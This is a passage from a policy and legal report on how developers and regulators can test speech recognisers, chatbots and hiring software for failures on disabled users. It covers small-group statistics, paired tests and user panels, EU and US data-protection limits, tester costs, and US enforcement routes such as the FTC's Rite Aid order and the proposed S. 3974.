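The same problem would affect the booking line. Suppose the developer tests 140 disabled callers, ten of whom have severe dysarthria, and 140 non-disabled callers. The line fails six of the ten callers with severe dysarthria, seven of the other 130 disabled callers, and seven of the non-disabled callers. Overall it fails 9% of disabled callers and 5% of non-disabled callers, which is not a statistically significant difference. Yet it fails 60% of callers with severe dysarthria, which would be almost impossible by chance if their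 real failure rate were 5%.

If a test compares ten groups separately at a 5% significance level, a system that treats everyone equally has a 40% chance of failing at least one comparison. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each comparison fixes this but raises the number of people needed per group from about 140 to about 240. Another approach that needs fewer people is to treat any gap as provisional and retest that group with new people.

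Some statistical methods can make test results more reliable for small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that testers tend to drop tiny groups or merge them into an "other" category. It proposes a model that estimates results for all groups together and can be reliable for groups of fewer than 25. *SureMap* (2024) is designed for the common case in which many customers buy the same speech recogniser and each tests it on its own users. One surgery may have three patients with severe dysarthria, but 200 surgeries could have 600 between them. Both methods assume that groups or customers have something in common, so they will be least reliable for people unlike anyone else in the data.

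### What works when groups are tiny

A functional test set is a fixed collection of difficult cases, such as a caller who repeats the first sounds of words or pauses for six seconds. If a system fails a case, that proves it has the fault without any need for statistics, and a regulator can confirm the result by running the same recording. Passing proves little about how the system would handle other callers, and developers can train their systems on a public set until they pass it. A regulator could prevent this by keeping its own recordings secret, much as Zheng and colleagues tested the systems in their competition on unfamiliar speakers.

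**Paired tests** change one feature and leave everything else alone. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) describes lenders whose models treat correct capital letters in a loan application as a sign of creditworthiness, which may penalise people with dyslexia. A tester could submit 100 applications twice, once with the capitals wrong, and count only those whose result changes. Suppose six change from approval to refusal and none change the other way. If capitals had no real effect, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so this is strong evidence that the model penalises incorrect capitals. The test reveals only problems the tester thought of, and it does not show how many people with dyslexia make these errors.

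**Expert and user panels.** Chatbots produce failures that no error rate captures. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) developed categories of harm with disabled people, including more than 100 workshop participants. They then put 175 prompts to three language models, from Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Four raters with experience of disability judged the answers, with two raters for each answer. In one example, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for everything that could go wrong outside, and gets a full list. Two automated filters caught only 1% and 2% of the answers that the raters considered harmful.

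The raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 answers. A fifth person settled these, and 23.6% of all the answers were judged harmful. That share would have been 13% if the researchers had counted none of the disputed answers as harmful, and 40% if they had counted all of them. A regulator should therefore insist that the developer choose its rule for disputes beforehand. The fifth rater had no experience of disability and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category. Panels can find and explain harms, but four people cannot represent everyone, and the team had no deaf members. The researchers also work for Microsoft, whose model came out best, although the raters did not know which model had written each answer.

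In a severity-weighted case review, reviewers read every failure and weight it by its consequences. If making a caller repeat herself counts as 1 and missing an emergency counts as 50, a system with ten repetitions scores 10, and a system with nine repetitions and one missed emergency scores 59. The weights are a judgement, so the developer should publish them. Kim and colleagues rated urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separately, since dangerous cooking advice may not break any law and telling blind people not to vote may not injure anyone. Case review shows which failures to fix first, but it cannot estimate how often they happen.

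After release, the developer can monitor the system by counting calls in which it asks people to repeat themselves and, with the callers' permission, listening to a sample of them. English surgeries already record patients' communication needs, so a surgery could also compare the outcomes of those patients' calls with those of other calls, subject to data protection law. Monitoring can reveal failures that testers did not foresee, but it cannot prove that there are none, because people who give up are missing from the figures. It also comes too late for the first people harmed, and Kim and colleagues point out that some harms happen the moment someone reads an answer.

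Some critics think better measurement misses the point. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) argues that fairness research tries to improve systems without questioning the structures that disadvantage disabled people, and one of its cases is AI that diagnoses autism. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticizes developers for treating disabled people as passive objects of protection when they could be co-creators. Error rates are still useful, because somebody needs to notice when a caller cannot get an appointment. But these criticisms are a good reason to involve disabled people before the developer chooses its tasks and limits, when they can still say that a surgery should not use the system at all.

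### Legal limits on collecting disability data

An American employer cannot sort its own applicants into these groups, because section 12112(d) of the U.S. Code bars it from asking about disability before a job offer. The ADA National Network's *Revisiting Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA* explains that employers had used such information to screen out people with invisible conditions such as epilepsy, whether or not they could do the job. After making an offer, an employer may require a medical examination if every new employee in the same job category has one, but by then the software has already rejected the people the test is about. Federal contractors used to invite applicants to disclose a disability voluntarily on a government form, but according to DLA Piper's *US federal*, they had to stop using it by 21 September 2026.

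Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and Britain, disability counts as health data. Article 9 therefore requires an organisation to have an ordinary legal basis for using it and to meet one of ten further conditions, such as explicit consent or substantial public interest. Binns and Kirkham explain that consent is a poor basis when an employer asks its staff, who may not feel free to refuse. Data that reveals a disability can also qualify, so a recording of slurred speech may be health data even if nobody has labelled it.

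The EU's AI Act gives developers another legal basis. Until July 2026 this was Article 10(5), and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions from November, still uses that number. The Digital Omnibus deleted the paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use health data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet six conditions:

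- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy
- only authorised people have access
- no other party receives or accesses the data
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a also lets deployers and the developers of other AI systems use such data under the same conditions, and it is already in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

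The fourth and fifth conditions protect testers but make the test harder to check. An outside auditor may not be able to hear the recordings, and the developer may have rightly deleted them by the time a regulator arrives two years later. The developer should keep everything that does not identify anyone: the dated plan, the software version, the scripts, the number of people who dropped out, and totals for each task and group. A regulator with its own secret recordings could then run a new test and see whether the results were similar.

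Using paid volunteers avoids several of these problems. Someone who answers an advertisement to test a telephone line is not applying for a job, so the ADA's ban on asking applicants about disabilities does not apply. She can refuse without losing anything, so her consent is much more likely to be valid under the GDPR. A university or disability organisation should hold the data, so that no employer acquires a list of disabled people who might later apply to it.

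Recruiting volunteers does not remove every legal limit. The European Union describes Article 4a as a legal basis, which suggests that a developer relying on consent doesn't need it. But the amended Article 10 also refers to Article 4a's criteria for test data, so it is unclear whether the six conditions apply to volunteers' data too. In the United States, the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* says that residents of Illinois, Washington and Texas cannot currently take part because of state privacy laws.

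### Pay, cost and the burden on testers

The Speech Accessibility Project pays each participant $180 for 600 recordings, and up to $90 to a caregiver who helps. Lingraphica tells stroke survivors in its notice to expect about seven hours of recording, so the pay is roughly $26 an hour for the speaker and up to $13 for the caregiver. At these rates, a one-hour session with 138 callers with dysarthria, their caregivers and 138 other callers would cost about $9,000. Testing five functional groups against one shared comparison group would cost about $30,000. Finding the testers and scoring their calls would probably cost more than the fees. A company selling to hundreds of surgeries could afford this but a single surgery could not, which is another reason to make the developer responsible for the main test.

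Existing recordings can reduce the cost. About 2,000 people had contributed to the Speech Accessibility Project by the end of September 2025, and companies that sign its data agreement may use the recordings in commercial development. However, the set that Moure and colleagues used included stroke survivors but had no clinicians' ratings of them that the researchers could use. Recordings also cannot show whether a caller would have given up.

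Seven hours is a long time for someone who tires when speaking, and the project allows stroke survivors up to three months. It collects so much because developers train on its recordings, whereas a test needs only a few from each person. Kim and colleagues limited rating sessions to 60–90 minutes and let raters skip categories they found distressing. Developers that follow the same advice will all ask the same few people with rare conditions for help. If the developers paid for one shared test set, held by someone independent, these people would not have to repeat the same sentences for each company.

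## Could a court or agency require testing without a new law?

Courts and agencies could use existing US law to make some organisations test for failures on disabled users. The Justice Department could write a rule for public bodies, a judge can order tests after finding discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already ordered one company to measure error rates by disability. None of these powers covers every developer. Since April 2025, the federal government has been scaling back action against unintended discrimination.

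### Does existing law already imply a duty?

Title I of the ADA requires employers to "select and administer" tests that measure an applicant's skill, not an impairment. Public bodies must communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. Supporters of an implied duty to test argue that nobody can deliberately meet either requirement without knowing how their software performs for disabled people. The judges in *Bridges* reasoned similarly, although Britain's equality duty governs how public bodies make decisions, while the ADA mostly governs results.

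The argument has some support from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. In June 2026 the office attacked the Uniform Guidelines, under which employers must validate a hiring test only if it has an adverse impact. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it objects that an employer often will not know about an adverse impact until it does a study. The office meant this as a criticism, because it thinks such studies push employers to make decisions by race. But the objection shows that a ban on unintended effects gives organisations a reason to measure them.

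Having a reason to test does not create a legal duty to do so. The statutes mostly ban bad results and leave the rest to individual accommodation, and in *Choate* the Supreme Court declined to interpret section 504 as requiring advance impact studies.

Opponents can also argue that nobody has had notice of a testing rule. This objection has a constitutional basis for organisations that take federal money, because the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst* (1981) that Congress must state the conditions on its grants unambiguously, and section 504 does not mention tests.

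The argument against a free-standing duty to test is stronger, so a court is unlikely to hold an organisation liable only for failing to test. A claimant who has been harmed can still use the lack of testing as evidence. That evidence would weaken the defendant's case most where the defendant has the burden of proof, for example where an employer must show that its criterion is job-related.

### New regulations under the ADA and section 504

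In the ADA, Congress told the Attorney General to write regulations for public bodies and businesses, and the EEOC to write them for employers. Agencies required evaluations in the 1992 self-evaluation rule for public bodies and the 2024 health rule on decision support tools. Those rules would be precedents for requiring cities to test a voice system with people who have speech disabilities before switching it on.

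Opponents would probably challenge a Justice Department testing requirement under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best interpretation themselves, although an agency keeps some discretion where Congress has delegated a choice to it. The department would argue that testing is a way to carry out the ban on discrimination, and a city would reply that the department had invented a separate obligation.

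The department could reduce this risk by tying the rule to the outcome the statute protects. For example, it could presume that an untested voice system does not communicate effectively, and let the city rebut that presumption by showing that the system works for disabled callers.

The present Justice Department is unlikely to write such a rule. In *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act* (18 June 2026), its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that regulations requiring states to treat people with mental disabilities in "the most integrated setting appropriate" to their needs go beyond section 504 and Title II, because those laws ban only unjustified differences in treatment between people in similar situations. The office also noted that Congress expressly required integrated settings in Title III, and inferred that Congress deliberately left this requirement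 out of Title II. A city could use the same reasoning against a testing rule.

The office limited its opinion to integration and acknowledged that most federal appeals courts read the leading case, *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), differently. Scott, Raskin and Pallone, three senior House Democrats, told the acting Attorney General that enforcing the opinion would be a "stunning reversal of decades of effort".

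Even if a testing rule were valid, only the government might be able to enforce it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue under regulations that ban more than the underlying statute does. In *Iverson v. City of Boston* (2006), the First Circuit applied this to the ADA, holding that disabled residents could not sue a city for failing to do its self-evaluation. Residents could still sue over an inaccessible service, but only after encountering the problem.

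### Would a test be too expensive or change the service?

Public bodies and businesses need not take steps that would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter what they provide. Employers have a similar defence, undue hardship, against requests for accommodation.

These defences apply more readily to repairs than to tests. Counting how often a telephone line fails 30 callers with slurred speech does not alter the service. Paying each caller for an hour would cost about $800 in total fees at the Speech Accessibility Project's rate. A village clinic might still claim that the full cost of a test is an undue burden, but its supplier would find that hard to argue.

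If the test revealed a serious failure, the clinic could argue that it cannot afford to retrain the recogniser. It would still have to give the affected callers another effective way to get through, such as speaking to a member of staff.

### FCC rules and government purchasing

The FCC already requires telephone companies to evaluate accessibility during design, but lets them decide whether to include disabled people. It could try to make including them mandatory. It has less freedom to set a maximum error rate for captions, because the 2010 Act bars it from mandating technical standards except as a safe harbour, a standard that companies can choose to meet as proof of compliance. The FCC would also struggle to cover chatbots, which fall outside the Act's definition of messaging. Only the FCC can enforce these duties, so customers cannot sue companies that skip the tests.

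The government has more freedom as a buyer. Section 508 requires federal technology to give disabled people access "comparable" to other people's, unless this would be an undue burden. The Access Board, which writes the Section 508 standards, could add a criterion on how accurately a product recognises atypical speech. An agency could also ask for error rates in its contracts. These requirements would apply only to developers that choose to sell to the government, and a later administration could drop them. But a developer that tested a speech recogniser for one federal customer would know how the same model performs for all its customers.

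Conditions on grants are harder to impose, because Congress controls federal spending. In its June disability opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that an agency can add a condition only if a statute authorises it. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the funding. A condition requiring hospitals to test the software they use on patients would probably meet that standard, but the department would still need a statute that authorises it.

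### Court orders and damages

A judge who finds discrimination can order a defendant to change its practices and check the results. The court in *Payan* ordered periodic assessments of the college's software, and the judge in the Idaho case told the state to test its Medicaid formula regularly. So a court can require testing without a testing statute, but in both cases the plaintiffs first had to prove that the organisation had broken the law.

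The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that an injunction should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, so an order against one hospital would not bind others that use the same recogniser. To get an injunction, the plaintiff must also be likely to face the problem again. A patient who rings the same clinic every month can show this more easily than a job applicant who has since found other work.

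The threat of damages gives companies only a weak incentive to test without an order when any discrimination would be unintentional. An applicant who proves that software screened her out unintentionally can get back pay, the job and legal fees, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress limited to intentional discrimination and failures to accommodate. Under Title II and section 504, most appeals courts award damages only for intentional discrimination, which usually includes "deliberate indifference", or knowing that harm was likely and doing nothing. Neither law allows punitive damages, and the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under section 504 in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). That ruling matters for a patient whom a telephone system repeatedly humiliates, because she may have lost no money.

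### The Rite Aid order

In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of unfairly using facial recognition to look for shoplifters. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches and flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that the FTC also accused the company of failing to test the technology's accuracy or assess whether it would harm some groups more than others.

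Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Before using any other automated biometric system for security or surveillance, it must test the system, and then repeat the test at least once a year. The tests must:

- replicate the conditions in which the company will use the system
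- use only people who have given their consent
- measure how often the results are wrong, and identify why
- measure any statistically significant variation by characteristics such as "race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age, or disability (alone or in combination)".

The FTC's order against Rite Aid names disability, although the agency's allegations mostly concerned race and gender. It also requires Rite Aid to make suppliers hand over the information it needs for its assessments, which would stop a vendor from keeping its results secret. The company may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wanted industry to treat the order as a "baseline" for fairness programmes (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice*, 2023).

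The order's definition of biometric information includes voices, gaits and typing patterns. If Rite Aid had checked customers' identities by voice before discussing their prescriptions, it would have had to find out whether the check failed for people whose speech had changed after a stroke. A telephone line that only transcribed refill requests would fall outside the order, because it would not serve a security purpose. The words "statistically significant" also leave a gap, since a company could pass by testing very few people.

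The FTC can repeat this approach only where a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A false accusation of theft fits this standard well. A clinic could argue that callers can avoid injury by pressing a key to reach a person, but callers who do not know about the key cannot do that.

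A settlement binds one company and sets no precedent. Rite Aid was also an unusual defendant, already in bankruptcy and under an FTC order from 2010. It closed its last shops in October 2025, so it may never have run the tests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, which makes similar orders less likely for now.

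### How much of the federal retreat affects disability?

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, sought to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order cannot repeal a statute, but it can direct agencies to drop certain cases. The Justice Department presented the June opinion on Title VII as part of carrying out the order.

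| Federal step | Covers | Effect on disability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, April 2025 | Disparate-impact enforcement generally | Fewer cases brought by agencies |
| Opinion of 9 June 2026 | Title VII | None directly, but employers may borrow its arguments |
| Opinion of 18 June 2026 | Section 504 and Title II | Direct, but limited to integrated settings |
| Plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines | Tests that disadvantage people by race, sex or ethnic group | None, as the guidelines never covered disability |

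National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) reports that the EEOC has also dropped disparate-impact cases. It gives January 2027 as the projected end date for the Uniform Guidelines, though the EEOC had not issued the final rule when the article was written.

The 9 June opinion never mentions the ADA, and its main argument does not apply well to disability. The office thinks that fear of liability makes employers take race into account, which the Constitution almost always forbids. It set age discrimination aside because age is not a "suspect class", a category that courts examine with particular suspicion. Disability is not a suspect class either. The ADA also requires employers to treat some disabled people differently, for example by changing a test for an applicant with dysarthria.

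The opinion could still influence disability cases through its reading of "business necessity". The office argues that under Title VII an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and that aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. The ADA's screen-out rule uses the same phrase, so an employer could ask a court to read it just as loosely. The applicant could answer that the ADA, unlike Title VII, also requires the employer to show that she could not do the job with a reasonable accommodation.

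Congress wrote the screen-out rules for employers and private businesses into the ADA itself, so no agency can remove them. The rules for public bodies under Title II are in the Justice Department's regulations and are easier to change. In December 2025 the department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. Doing the same under Title II would be harder, because the ADA requires the Title II regulations to be consistent with 1978 rules that banned methods of administration with discriminatory effects.

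Private claimants can sue whatever the agencies do, and states can enforce their own laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general jointly declared in September that disparate-impact liability remains valid.

### When test results become evidence

The rules on damages make testing risky for public bodies and others that receive federal money. Suppose two hospitals use the same speech recogniser, and only one has tested it. That hospital found that the recogniser adds sentences that patients with aphasia never said, but kept using it unchanged. If the recogniser then harms a patient at each hospital, the patient at the hospital that tested has much better evidence of deliberate indifference, and so a better chance of damages. A hospital that tests and then fixes the problem is safer than either, but a lawyer who doubts that the hospital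 will pay for a fix may advise against the test.

One answer is to make the results privileged if the organisation acts on them. Congress did this for lenders in 1996. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can withhold the results from regulators and claimants if it takes appropriate corrective action, but it loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. This serves the public better than the protection Workday got for its bias tests as legal advice, which does not depend on fixing anything. But claimants would still not see the results.

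A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it follows an approved procedure, but only for as long as the government maintains the safe harbour. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines gave employers a defence if they adopted affirmative action plans in good faith. The EEOC has now proposed to repeal the guidelines, and CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans* explains that this would remove the defence even for existing plans. Developers would therefore want a testing safe harbour in a statute.

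Disabled people would have reason to oppose a broad safe harbour for developers whose products pass an approved test. A speech recogniser could pass and still fail someone whose speech differs from every tester's. A fair version would limit penalties and punitive damages but still let that person seek an accommodation or a court order.

If disclosure were mandatory, organisations could not stay ignorant of failures by choosing not to test. But disclosure works badly if each company picks its own method, as New York's audits showed. The best combination is probably a required test with a fixed method and published results, plus a conditional privilege for any further tests a company runs to find out what is wrong. Regulators could then see the basic figures, and engineers could investigate problems without creating evidence for the other side in a lawsuit. Only a legislature could enact all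 of this.

### What S. 3974 would change

Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced S. 3974 in March 2026 with fellow Democrats Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act of 2026* (2026), would bind "commercial providers", meaning companies that design or develop websites and applications for employers, public bodies and businesses open to the public. This would be a major change from the ADA, under which an applicant suing a vendor has to argue that the vendor is an employer's agent. The bill would also cover businesses without a physical location, which would settle the appeals courts' dispute over websites.

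The bill's definition of "accessible" covers more than the interface, because software would have to let disabled people communicate and "be understood as effectively as" others. Video interview software that could not transcribe slurred speech would probably break this rule even if every button worked with a screen reader. But commercial providers would only have a duty to make software accessible, so a company whose software unfairly ranked CVs in the background could argue that applicants never use it. A firm that sells a general speech recogniser to other developers could argue that it did not build an application for a covered organisation. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a telephone line like Emma, because the definitions concern web content and software that runs on a device.

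The bill does not require companies to test. Small organisations could get grants of up to $10,000 for auditing, testing and repairs, but these would be optional. The Justice Department and the EEOC would have two years to issue standards for giving disabled users "equally effective experiences". They could try to include a testing requirement, which would be easier to defend under *Loper Bright* than one issued now, because Congress would have expressly told them to set standards for effectiveness.

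The bill would make liability a much stronger incentive. Disabled people could sue without first complaining to an agency, and could claim compensatory and punitive damages. An employer could sue the vendor that supplied its inaccessible software. Vendors could raise their own undue burden and fundamental alteration defences. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
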